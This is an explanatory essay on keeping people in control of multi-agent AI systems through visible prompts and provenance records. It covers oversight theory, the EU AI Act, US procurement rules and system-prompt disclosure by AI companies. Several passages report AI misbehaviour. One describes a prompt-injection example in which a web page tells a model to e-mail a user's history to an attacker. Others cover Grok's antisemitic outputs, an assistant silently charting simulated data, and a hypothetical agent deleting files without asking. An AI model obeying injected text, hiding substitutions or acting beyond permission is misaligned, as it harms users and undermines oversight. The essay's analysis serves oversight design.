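# Keeping people in control of multi-agent AI systems through visible, editable prompts and provenance records

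## What does it take for a person to control the output of several AI agents?

In a multi-agent AI system, several language models, or agents, each follow their own instructions to work on parts of one task and pass text to one another. Companies use such systems to research questions, write software and draft documents. A person, the decision-maker, still has to decide what to do with the result and answer for that decision, but often sees only the finished text. One proposed remedy is to show the decision-maker the agents' instructions, let the decision-maker edit them, and keep a record that links each part of the result to the steps it came from. Whether this helps depends on what control requires.

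### How several agents produce one text

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. The prompt includes instructions ("estimate the running costs") and any accompanying material, such as a spreadsheet or another model's draft. The company behind a product usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before anything the user types.

A model by itself answers once and stops. An agent is a model inside a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, breaks this loop down into planning a step, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome and repeating. The tools might be a web search or a program that runs code. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back to it as more text. So after a few rounds, much of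 what steers an agent is text that no person wrote.

Two or more agents form a multi-agent system once they can affect each other's actions or knowledge, whether through messages or a shared file. An orchestrator, which may itself be an agent, often divides the task among them.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the research feature of the AI assistant Claude, which works this way. A lead agent reads the user's question, writes a plan and creates subagents. It gives each subagent a written task with an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. The subagents search in parallel and condense what they find. The lead agent merges their findings and decides whether more searches are needed. A separate agent then matches claims to sources before the user receives the report.

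A multi-agent system turns a question into a report by way of a plan, a set of task descriptions, search results, several summaries and a merged draft. Anthropic found that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a chat does. One vague line in an intermediate step can skew the whole result. When an early version of the lead agent gave the short instruction "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

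Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect their agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools, which already assign sub-tasks to worker agents.

### An invented example: forty electric buses

A fictional city has to decide whether to buy 40 electric buses instead of diesel ones. It gives the question to four AI agents. A researcher gathers facts, a cost analyst calculates the costs, a critic looks for objections, and a writer turns the material into a memo.

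The 40 electric buses together cost $4 million more than diesel buses and run for 12 years. Diesel energy costs $30,000 per bus a year. For electricity, the analyst's prompt contains a fixed figure of $18,000 per bus a year. The calculation then goes like this:

- Energy saving per bus and year: $30,000 − $18,000 = $12,000
- Energy saving for the fleet: $12,000 × 40 buses × 12 years = $5.76 million
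- Net saving: $5.76 million − $4 million = $1.76 million

The decision-maker sees only the memo, which reports a net saving of $1.76 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the cost of electricity. The analyst was instructed to use $18,000 per bus a year, and so never had to find out what this city would pay. Every extra $1,000 in that figure reduces the net saving by $480,000. At roughly $21,700 the saving is gone, and above that the city loses money on the purchase. A critic that takes the $18,000 as given would not find this problem by checking the multiplication.

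### How much of the work never reaches a person

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best count so far for judging how unusual this city's position is. It covers 40 popular open-source agentic systems, ranging from coding tools and research assistants to a trading system in which a "bull" agent and a "bear" agent rebut each other.

The percentages are easy to misread without knowing what the researchers counted. They first looked for every place in the code where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. Automatic analysis found 1,226 candidates, of which 496 were real. A single reply can contain several results with different uses, such as the choice of a tool and a paragraph for a report, so the researchers split the replies into 917 separate outputs. They then traced how the code uses each output. The program might display it to the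 user, store it as data, put it into another model's prompt, let it decide which operation comes next, or run it as code. AI agents did most of this tracing, and human reviewers checked it, using a random sample for the last step.

Of the outputs, 71% were used only by the program itself or other models, and 48% could reach execution or control flow, the part of a program that determines what runs next. Of the outputs that could reach either one, 73% were never shown to a person. In six systems, models passed outputs to other models in chains, the longest of which had 12 steps.

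STORM, a research system, shows how weak such a link can be. It prompts a model to judge whether the user's topic is appropriate and to answer "Yes." or "No." The program tests only whether the reply starts with "No", so any other reply, including a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer, lets the topic through. Someone who sees only that the topic was accepted cannot tell whether the model approved it or gave a garbled reply.

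The numbers count paths in code, so a call that runs a thousand times a day counts the same as one that hardly ever runs. An output that *can* reach a decision may not change any given run. The systems also differ a lot (among the coding tools, the share of outputs that could reach a decision ranged from 0% to 100%), and closed commercial products may differ from all of them. Some of the text behind the 71% may still be in a log. Much of that text is presumably routine system output that no decision-maker would want to read, but the one line the city needs is mixed in with it.

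### Seeing, changing, and doing so in time

To control the output of several AI agents, the decision-maker must be able to see what matters and change it before the result takes effect.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have enough knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), the power to make a relevant difference ("causal power"), self-control, and the intention to do the job properly.

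Seeing corresponds to epistemic access, which does not require complete knowledge. The person has to know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would avert it. By that standard, several hundred pages of agent messages may help the decision-maker no more than the memo alone.

Changing corresponds to causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where the person's interventions are ignored by default. A text box that let the city's decision-maker edit the analyst's prompt would also be a pseudo-option if nothing was recalculated afterwards.

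Timing is more complicated because it depends on both the person and the machine. Knowing *when* to act is part of epistemic access, and staying attentive long enough to act is part of self-control. If the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, oversight fails even if every screen and button works. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the same four requirements and adds that the job should be designed to be meaningful to the people who do it. On the machine's side, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents and subagents can interact at superhuman speed and take actions that may be impossible to roll back.

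Timing is fairly easy for the city because its memo changes nothing until someone signs the purchase order. That may leave days to find the $18,000. After the order is signed, finding it mostly helps the inquiry.

Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee the others. For example, the city could display the analyst's prompt but let nobody edit it, or give the decision-maker full editing rights over prompts they never open.

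### Approving, supervising and reviewing

People can control agents at different moments. They can approve each step, with the system pausing for permission before, say, an agent deletes a file. They can supervise, watching while the agents keep working and stepping in to pause, redirect or take over. Or they can review the finished output, and perhaps the trace (the time-ordered log of the run), before they use it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists step confirmation and interruption as separate mechanisms, and adds a preview of the plan before consequential work begins. It argues that developers have to build each of these deliberately.

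Requiring approval lets a person stop any action before it happens, though a steady stream of requests can wear down their attention. It is poor at catching errors like the one in the bus memo, where no single search or calculation looks dangerous and a person could approve every one and still end up with the wrong answer. A supervisor would have to notice the $18,000 when it appeared. A reviewer has more time, but needs a way to trace the $1.76 million back to the figure it is based on.

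Less is known about how people control agents in practice. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. The developers rarely watched the agents at work, and most never made a point of looking at an agent's reasoning. They talked most about reviewing the work afterwards. They also prepared beforehand by writing standing instructions and agreeing on a plan with the agent. When an agent went astray mid-task, redirecting it often failed, and one developer described having to stop it, update the prompt and start over.

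Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same large company as the researchers, and all were experienced users, so the study shows what capable people do under good conditions. Developers can also run tests on an agent's code, and errors tend to surface quickly, although passing the tests does not prove the code right. A city official reading a memo about buses has no comparable way to check it.

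### Why checking is the hard part

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. One cause is automation bias, a tendency to favour what an automated system suggests and to discount evidence against it. According to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. The decision-maker reading the bus memo could make both errors. They may sign because the memo shows a saving, and may never ask about electricity because no agent mentioned it.

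People also often reject correct advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task in which an AI sometimes contradicted a participant's first answer. Members of the public switched to incorrect advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they switched to incorrect advice. The experiment didn't test how often people miss something an AI fails to mention. Still, it is evidence against the idea that people simply believe machines. A general warning to trust the agents less could make the city's decisions worse, because the city would reject some correct memos.

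*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why checking is so hard in industrial control rooms and, to a lesser extent, cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, plus the duty of watching the automation. But even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

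Taking over is no easier, because someone who has to step in suddenly has no feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come in a quarter to half an hour early to get one. The plant's owners also ask the operator to check a computer they installed because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the operator cannot verify the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

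Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents. The person in charge now has to follow plans, tool calls and messages between agents that arrive faster than anyone can properly review them. Long use of such systems, they argue, also erodes the skills that the review requires. This is a position paper, and some of the evidence on lost skills is still early.

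The half-hour limit concerns people who watch for rare events, as control-room operators do, so it applies to live supervision of agents but not to a decision-maker who can take a day over a memo. Another of Bainbridge's points is more relevant to the memo. If an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the result cannot trace back through the decisions to find where the disagreement begins. A city treasurer who thinks a total of $1.76 million is too good to be true has the same problem if there is no way to trace it back to the $18,000.

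## What do design guidelines and the law ask for?

A treasurer can trace a doubtful total only if the system is designed to allow it. Interface designers have published advice on how to build such systems since the 1990s, and lawmakers have recently added legal duties, but prompts play only a small part in both.

### Design advice, from e-mail assistants to agents

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research wrote *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) about software that sometimes acts on its own. His example was a program that read a user's e-mail and offered to add meetings to a calendar. Because such a program has to guess what the user wants, Horvitz advised designers to weigh the benefit of acting against the consequences of a wrong guess, to have the program ask when an uncertainty matters, and to make the service easy to start, stop and refine.

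Twenty years later, Saleema Amershi and colleagues condensed the advice from the intervening years into 18 rules in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019). Some rules cover a person's first encounter with a system, which should make clear what it can do and how well. Others cover what happens when the system gets something wrong. It should be easy to dismiss or correct, and it should explain why it did what it did. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) extended these ideas to agents. It called for "legibility of agent activity", meaning that people can see what an agent is doing and why, as well as approval for consequential actions and a reliable way to interrupt the agent.

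Horvitz and Amershi also contributed to a longer account of what changes when software can plan and use tools. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, start from research on how people converse. A user and an agent need "common ground", a working agreement about what the user wants and how the agent will go about it. Stating the goal does not establish this, because the user still has to check what the agent made of it. The paper lists twelve problems that designers have to solve:

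- The user has to convey the goal, the preferences to respect along the way, and what the agent should do differently next time.
- The agent has to convey what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has caused, and whether it has reached the goal.
- In all of this, designers have to decide how the user can verify the agent's behaviour, how to keep that behaviour consistent, how much detail to give, and which past exchanges the agent should draw on.

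One of their examples resembles the bus memo. They asked ChatGPT to plot features from a public dataset about leaves, and it charted simulated data because the tool it used to run code had no internet access. A user who knew that ChatGPT could browse the web would have had no reason to expect this. That model is long out of date, but simulated data still looks as tidy in a chart as real data.

An agent can tell the user too little or too much. In one hypothetical case, an agent that manages storage deletes project files without asking. In another, an agent that runs a social media account reports every draft and schedule change, and the user overlooks the one important notice, that a post now coincides with a sensitive industry event. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask permission for steps that are costly, irreversible or possibly against the user's wishes, and otherwise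 perhaps just proceed. The agent should tell the user about surprising steps before taking them.

That advice works for deleted files but would do little for the city, because nothing marks the $18,000 as risky or surprising.

For finished work, the paper proposes an overview that lets the user drill down into what the agent did, and citations that connect its output to primary sources. These would help more with the bus memo, because a reader who looked for the source of the electricity price would find none and have good reason to ask where the price came from. The paper also praises ChatGPT's list of facts it remembers about the user, who can inspect the list and delete entries. It mentions research on helping users edit and improve prompts, but only in passing.

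The twelve problems come from the researchers' experience building agents and from earlier literature. Most of the examples are hypothetical, and the paper does not test whether the remedies work.

### What builders mean by transparency

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company about what transparency means to them. Each had built at least a prototype of a multi-agent system and used it in daily work. Eight had technical roles such as software development, and five had roles such as product management and design.

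The answers varied so much that the researchers sorted them by audience. Developers need to see the inner workings to find bugs. One participant wanted to see what information an agent had whenever it made a decision, "because that's where some corruption could happen". That happened in the bus example, where the analyst's prompt contained the $18,000.

Participants mostly recommended giving users less detail. They wanted products to explain in general terms how the system works and to state its limits as plainly as its abilities. Several wanted to show the agents' exchanges in a form that suits the work, perhaps a scrollable group chat for agents that converse and a diagram with arrows for a business process. One participant warned that agents "talk a lot", so users need to be able to jump to the relevant place.

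The remaining audience is governance, which includes auditors, regulators and the organisation's own compliance staff. They need to establish which data an agent used and how it reached an answer. For this they rely on audit logs, licence checks and model cards (short documents on a model's training, intended uses and known weaknesses).

Naik and colleagues point out that these needs can conflict. A full trace may overwhelm a user, and a summary that suits the user may leave out what an auditor needs. The conflict is harder for the city's decision-maker, who has an ordinary user's technical knowledge and an auditor's responsibilities. A high-level summary would explain that the system compares the costs of bus fleets and checks its own conclusions. That summary would be accurate and would make the memo more convincing, but it wouldn't help anyone find the $18,000. Several participants valued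 transparency because it builds trust, but trust is useful to the decision-maker only if it depends on how good the memo is.

The "catch-22" in the paper's title comes from one participant, who considered transparency "paramount to creating trust". But this participant expected potential adopters to demand proof that the system works first, and to ask to see how it works only after they had come to rely on it. Another participant similarly observed that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong.

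If that is typical, it creates a practical problem, because a system that only began keeping records this month has no record of last month's run. The researchers recommend building in some transparency from the start and adding tools for investigating failures. The case for recording early seems stronger than the case for displaying everything early, since a company can improve the display later but cannot recover a trace it never stored.

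The interviews show what some well-informed people think, but not how well their ideas work. The company may have resources and expertise that others lack, and the participants still regarded the technology as experimental. Everyone in the sample had built a system, so they were often speaking on behalf of non-technical users. The researchers excluded senior executives to avoid a top-down managerial view, which is reasonable for a study of builders but left out some of the people most likely to sign something based on an agent's report.

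### Six principles to test

The guidance overlaps enough to be summarized as six principles. Each describes something a product either does or doesn't do, and an experiment could measure whether doing it achieves its purpose.

1. Show the instructions that govern each agent, including those that agents write for one another. The decision-maker can then notice an assumption that entered the task before any work began. In the city's case, the analyst's prompt would have to be on view with the $18,000 in it.

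2. Let people edit the instructions and the plan before the agents carry them out. A correction is cheapest before other steps build on the error. A product that accepts the edit and ignores it offers only a pseudo-option.

3. Link each claim to the sources and steps behind it. A reader who doubts one number can then work backwards from it without reading the whole trace. For the memo, the path would run from the $1.76 million through the energy saving to the electricity price, and end at the prompt.

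4. Give a summary first and the details on demand. This saves the reader's attention for the places that deserve it. One could test it by timing how long an official takes to get from the memo to the $18,000, and by counting how many ever try.

5. Record what people change, approve and reject. If the $18,000 turns out to be wrong, the city needs to know whether the vendor, an agent or a colleague put it there. Such a record can also reveal that a reviewer approved 60 memos in a row without opening one.

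6. Let people stop the agents and reverse what they have done. This limits the damage from errors that everyone missed.

The design literature supports some of these practices better than others. In 1996, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman advised giving an overview first and details on demand, and in 1999 Horvitz recommended making systems easy to stop and correct. Most guidelines tend to recommend that a system explain its behaviour. Showing the prompt itself goes further, because it is the text the model received, while an explanation may omit the decisive line. Recording people's changes has the least support. Bansal and colleagues treat a user's correction mainly as feedback for the agent to learn from, and hardly at all as evidence of who decided what.

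The principles also compete. Putting every prompt on the screen satisfies the first and may ruin the fourth.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has rules on logging and human oversight that apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and the administration of justice, and AI in certain regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Choosing between diesel and electric buses is not on the list, so these rules would not help the city's treasurer even in Europe. They would apply if the city used the same four agents to shortlist applicants for bus driver jobs.

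The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the hiring example, the city is the deployer.

Logging starts with the provider, because a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

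Providers and deployers must both keep the logs they control. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the provider's duty, which refers to Article 19. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a purchase that takes 12 years to pay off, though a rejected job applicant would usually complain within that time.

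The word "events" is a difficulty for multi-agent systems because Article 12 neither requires logs to include the text that one agent passes to another nor rules it out. A log might contain the time of every model call, every tool used and every error, and still omit that text. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events are insufficient even when they include inputs and outputs, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from formal oversight that nobody exercised. A log of the system's activity would miss these failures, which is the reason for the fifth principle above. Outside biometric identification, Article 12 does not expressly require a record of what the human overseer did.

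The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk AI system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that state, among other things, its purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

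The rules on oversight itself, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, are the closest the Act comes to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
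- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. So a city could not satisfy the Act by assigning oversight to a trainee with no authority.

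The article names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a law, but it requires only that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of a tendency to over-rely on the system. Awareness may not change what a person does late in the day with many applicants left to check. The article also does not mention the opposite error, rejecting good advice, which was more common among both cadets and civilians in the West Point experiment.

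Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 do not mention prompts. A deployer could argue that Article 13 covers them because nobody can properly interpret a ranking of job applicants without the instructions that produced it. The provider could reply that accuracy figures and a guide to reading the scores are enough. The text allows both readings. The Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying these articles, and those could settle the question.

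Other provisions may give companies and regulators access to prompts, though still not the person who has to decide. The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), restate how a provider must deal with outside suppliers of models, tools or components. The two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider that assembles its system from other companies' agents could use this requirement to ask for the agents' prompts. The amendments also allow the AI Office, the EU's enforcement body, to order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. That power covers only certain systems, mainly those whose model and application come from the same company.

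The Omnibus left the articles on logging, information and oversight as they were but postponed them. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists it as Regulation 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The dates are now as follows:

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
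| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to any provider or deployer. A city that buys a hiring system in 2027, before the December deadline, could use it unchanged until August 2030 before the duties apply to it.

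### US federal procurement

The US government has addressed prompts as a buyer of AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the language models that federal agencies buy. Vought (2025) told agencies how to carry it out in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which issues such instructions to federal agencies.

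The order's first principle requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires them to be politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily access them. This exception gives vendors a reason to disclose such judgments. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the order, a vendor can meet the neutrality principle by revealing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documentation.

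The memo requires agencies to request a vendor's acceptable use policy, summary documents such as model cards, resources for users, and a way for users to send feedback, but it does not require them to request system prompts.

They appear in a further list, from which an agency may choose if it needs more information. It can ask for system-level prompts that guide how the model answers, particularly when information is incomplete, contradictory or ambiguous. It can ask a reseller or integrator to disclose any system prompts or filters it has added to another company's model. The list also includes tools that let the agency add its own system instructions, and features that cite sources or show where an output came from. The memo therefore touches on the first three principles above, but leaves each to the agency's discretion.

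If a federal agency had bought the bus system, its request would have to concern truthfulness or neutrality. A fixed electricity price is not partisan, but the agency could argue that the prompt caused the analyst to treat an uncertain figure as certain, which falls under truthfulness. The agency would have to suspect such a problem in advance, because the memo covers what a vendor reveals to a buyer and gives no right to the official who later reads the output.

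Vendors also can't disclose before a sale the prompts that a system writes while it runs. In Anthropic's research feature, for example, the lead agent writes the subagents' instructions after the user asks a question. An agency that had read every standing prompt would still need a record of the individual run to find out what the agents told one another.

Vought also acknowledges that an agency buying through a reseller depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate. Under the memo, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But they should treat the information requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying weak scrutiny to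 existing contracts. Unless the office extends it, the memo expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its issue and nine days after the EU's first high-risk duties begin.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, is still drafting a second set of rules. Its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was a draft contract clause for AI purchases in general. In June 2026 the agency proposed a heavily revised version about government data that language models process. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the main contractor would have to pass the requirements on to everyone in the supply chain, including developers and operators who never signed the government contract. That could ease the reseller problem, at least for the duties in the clause.

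Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision also added a trade-secret exemption to vendors' duty to provide documentation. A vendor that regards its system prompt as a trade secret could try to use this exemption to withhold it.

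## Who can see the prompts behind an AI product, and what do they contain?

The system prompt, which a vendor may keep secret, is only one of the texts that steer an AI product's agents. Several parties write these texts, sometimes while the system is running, and usually nobody sees all of them.

### The layers of instruction

Text can reach the city's cost analyst from five sources:

- The model maker sets rules for every product built on its model, such as a refusal to help make weapons. It trains many of these into the model and may also add hidden text to each request.
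- The vendor of the bus system (the "deployer" in much of the research, though not in the AI Act) writes the system prompt.
- The user types a question and may attach files.
- Search tools and other software return web pages, documents and results.
- An orchestrator, if the system has one, writes the analyst's task during the run.

The $18,000 could be a default the vendor set, a number a colleague typed, a figure from a web page about another city, or a plausible number an orchestrator used to fill a gap in the question. Who is responsible depends on the source, and publishing the system prompt would reveal only the vendor's default.

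Model makers train their models to rank these layers in case they conflict. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces one such ranking, which puts the system message first, then the user's message, then the model's own text, and last whatever its tools return. In the paper's example, a user asks for a basketball score, and one of the web results contains an instruction to e-mail the user's conversation history to an attacker. A model that follows the ranking reports the score and ignores the instruction. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

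A task that one agent writes for another has no obvious place in this ranking. It would rank near the bottom because a model wrote it, but the receiving agent may get it in the position meant for the user's request.

Vendors and outside developers can each add prompts without seeing what the others have added, as Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power*. They also gave six commercial models information about a person's demographic group, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message, and had the models describe various groups. All six produced more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt. Those models are old by now, and the effect may have changed. If it persists, someone who wants to reproduce an output needs to know both the wording of each piece of text and where it was placed.

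### What a published prompt leaves out

Anthropic has an unusually long public archive of its prompts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, notes that Anthropic released the prompt for Claude 3 in March 2024. Since August 2024, Anthropic has published the prompts for its web and mobile apps, along with later changes to them.

Anthropic's archive of system prompts is incomplete. Anthropic now explains on its *System prompts* page that, for current models, the archive contains one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search turned on use other versions, which Anthropic does not publish there. Because Claude's research feature relies on web search, someone with a report from it can't look up the prompt behind the report in this archive. An older copy of the page did not mention the unpublished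 versions, so readers could easily have assumed that the published text was all there was. The prompt updates also do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products.

Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks these prompts, compared the versions for two successive models in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. The newer version had a long section against reproducing lyrics, which Anthropic added within days of the news that two music publishers were suing it. That version no longer included the rules for ending an abusive conversation, but the new model could still describe them when Willison asked. According to its answer, they came from one of several blocks of text that the product adds depending on which features are on.

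A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, since the model may be mistaken or instructed not to reveal it. Here, the account is consistent with Willison's earlier finding that Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of the model's tools. A tool description states what a tool does and when to use it. If the bus system had a tool for looking up energy prices, and its description said it covered only diesel, the analyst would have had a reason to fall back on the $18,000 figure that nobody could learn from the system prompt.

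Some prompt text is hidden even from the companies that build on a model. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API without supplying it. GPT-5 gave the right date with or without a system prompt from Willison, so OpenAI was evidently adding text of its own. A vendor using GPT-5 could not then have published its product's full instructions. In late 2025, by contrast, xAI's public repository for its chatbot Grok included the text that xAI placed ahead of other developers' prompts, according to the Future of Life Institute.

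Software can also add instructions partway through a run. Since April 2026, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex have been able to set a goal, and the agent keeps working until it judges the goal complete or its budget runs out. Willison found that the software does this mainly by inserting two prompts at the end of a turn. Both prompts are public, but only a trace can show whether and when they were inserted in a particular run.

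A published system prompt can therefore help to explain a product's general habits. It is much less likely to explain one answer.

### Which companies publish their prompts

In both of its 2025 snapshots, from the summer and late in the year, the Future of Life Institute recorded no transparency about system prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of a Meta model can choose its prompt, but Meta kept the prompt of its own service secret.

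This had apparently not changed for chat assistants by April 2026, when Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish its chat systems' prompts. He left out xAI, whose page on the code-sharing site GitHub lists a public repository of prompts for the Grok assistant and the Grok bot on the social network X.

Some companies are more open about their coding tools. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* describes the command-line version of Codex as "fully open-source" and offers its standard prompt as a base for other developers. When xAI released the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, in July 2026, Willison found one prompt for the main agent and another for subagents, and only the second included an instruction not to reveal it to the user. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes the prompts for its chat apps but not for its coding tool, Claude Code.

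Outsiders can read the instructions in the Codex repository, but the files don't always explain why an instruction was added. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instructions for GPT-5.5 forbade it to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons and several other creatures unless they were relevant. Slashdot pointed out that the instructions for earlier models, in the same file, had no such rule. Readers could reasonably infer that the problem was new, but the file did not reveal its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explained that a reward used in training had encouraged talk of goblins. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit.

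Even someone who reads every file in the public Codex repository might miss part of the prompt. The first item in each request is a system message that OpenAI's servers control, according to *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (Vaughan, 2026).

### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after an embarrassment. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt and reversed it, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. It then put its prompts on GitHub and promised to update them regularly. The company had given much the same explanation in February, when Grok briefly suppressed replies about Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Donald Trump spreading disinformation.

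In July, Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". This time outsiders had a public history to search. Willison suspected a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". Using the dated changes in the repository, Neumann and colleagues followed what xAI did next:

| Date | Change to the published prompt |
|---|---|
| 9 July | xAI deletes the line about politically incorrect claims |
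| 12 July | It adds a milder line that permits such claims |
| 15 July | It removes a line that allowed vulgarity, and adds one requiring answers independent of the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" |

The last addition followed reports that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. Without the repository, outsiders would have had to take the company's word that it had changed anything.

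But in an explanation published on 12 July, xAI blamed the antisemitic remarks on different wording, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went into use.

Outsiders could therefore tell what xAI had published and when, but not what Grok had received on the day or what caused its behavior. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the prompt alone, because a small prompt change would not make other companies' models racist. If he is right, part of the fault lay in how xAI had trained the model.

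xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral posts about "MechaHitler". Those posts became part of the text steering the model, but an archive of system prompts would not contain them.

### What people want to see

Since most companies publish nothing, researchers who study prompts rely heavily on leaks. Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts in July 2025, of which only 32 came from official sources. Another 1,107 belonged to chatbots built for a single purpose, such as teaching German to beginners. The researchers read 41 prompts line by line to find recurring themes, then used a language model to search for themes across the whole collection. They grouped the results into seven topics:

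- the AI's role and identity
- its capabilities and special knowledge
- its style of communication
- safety, security and compliance with the law
- technical operation, including the tools it can use
- values and principles, such as objectivity
- the quality of its responses

They then surveyed 109 English speakers, most of whom used AI at least several times a week. Of these, 68% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, 21% said it depended on the situation, and 11% wanted none. Those who said it depended often mentioned the stakes, and one named legal, medical and financial advice as cases where the prompt should be visible. Although 73% of participants accepted security as a valid argument against disclosure, many of them still wanted it.

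Participants' interest in seeing prompts varied by topic. When they picked particular topics to learn about, they most often chose safety and compliance (20.5%) and response quality (20.2%), and least often technical operation (7.6%). That order makes sense for someone chatting with an assistant, but a person responsible for the work of several agents has more use for the technical instructions. The instructions about tools, for example, might explain why the analyst never looked up an electricity price.

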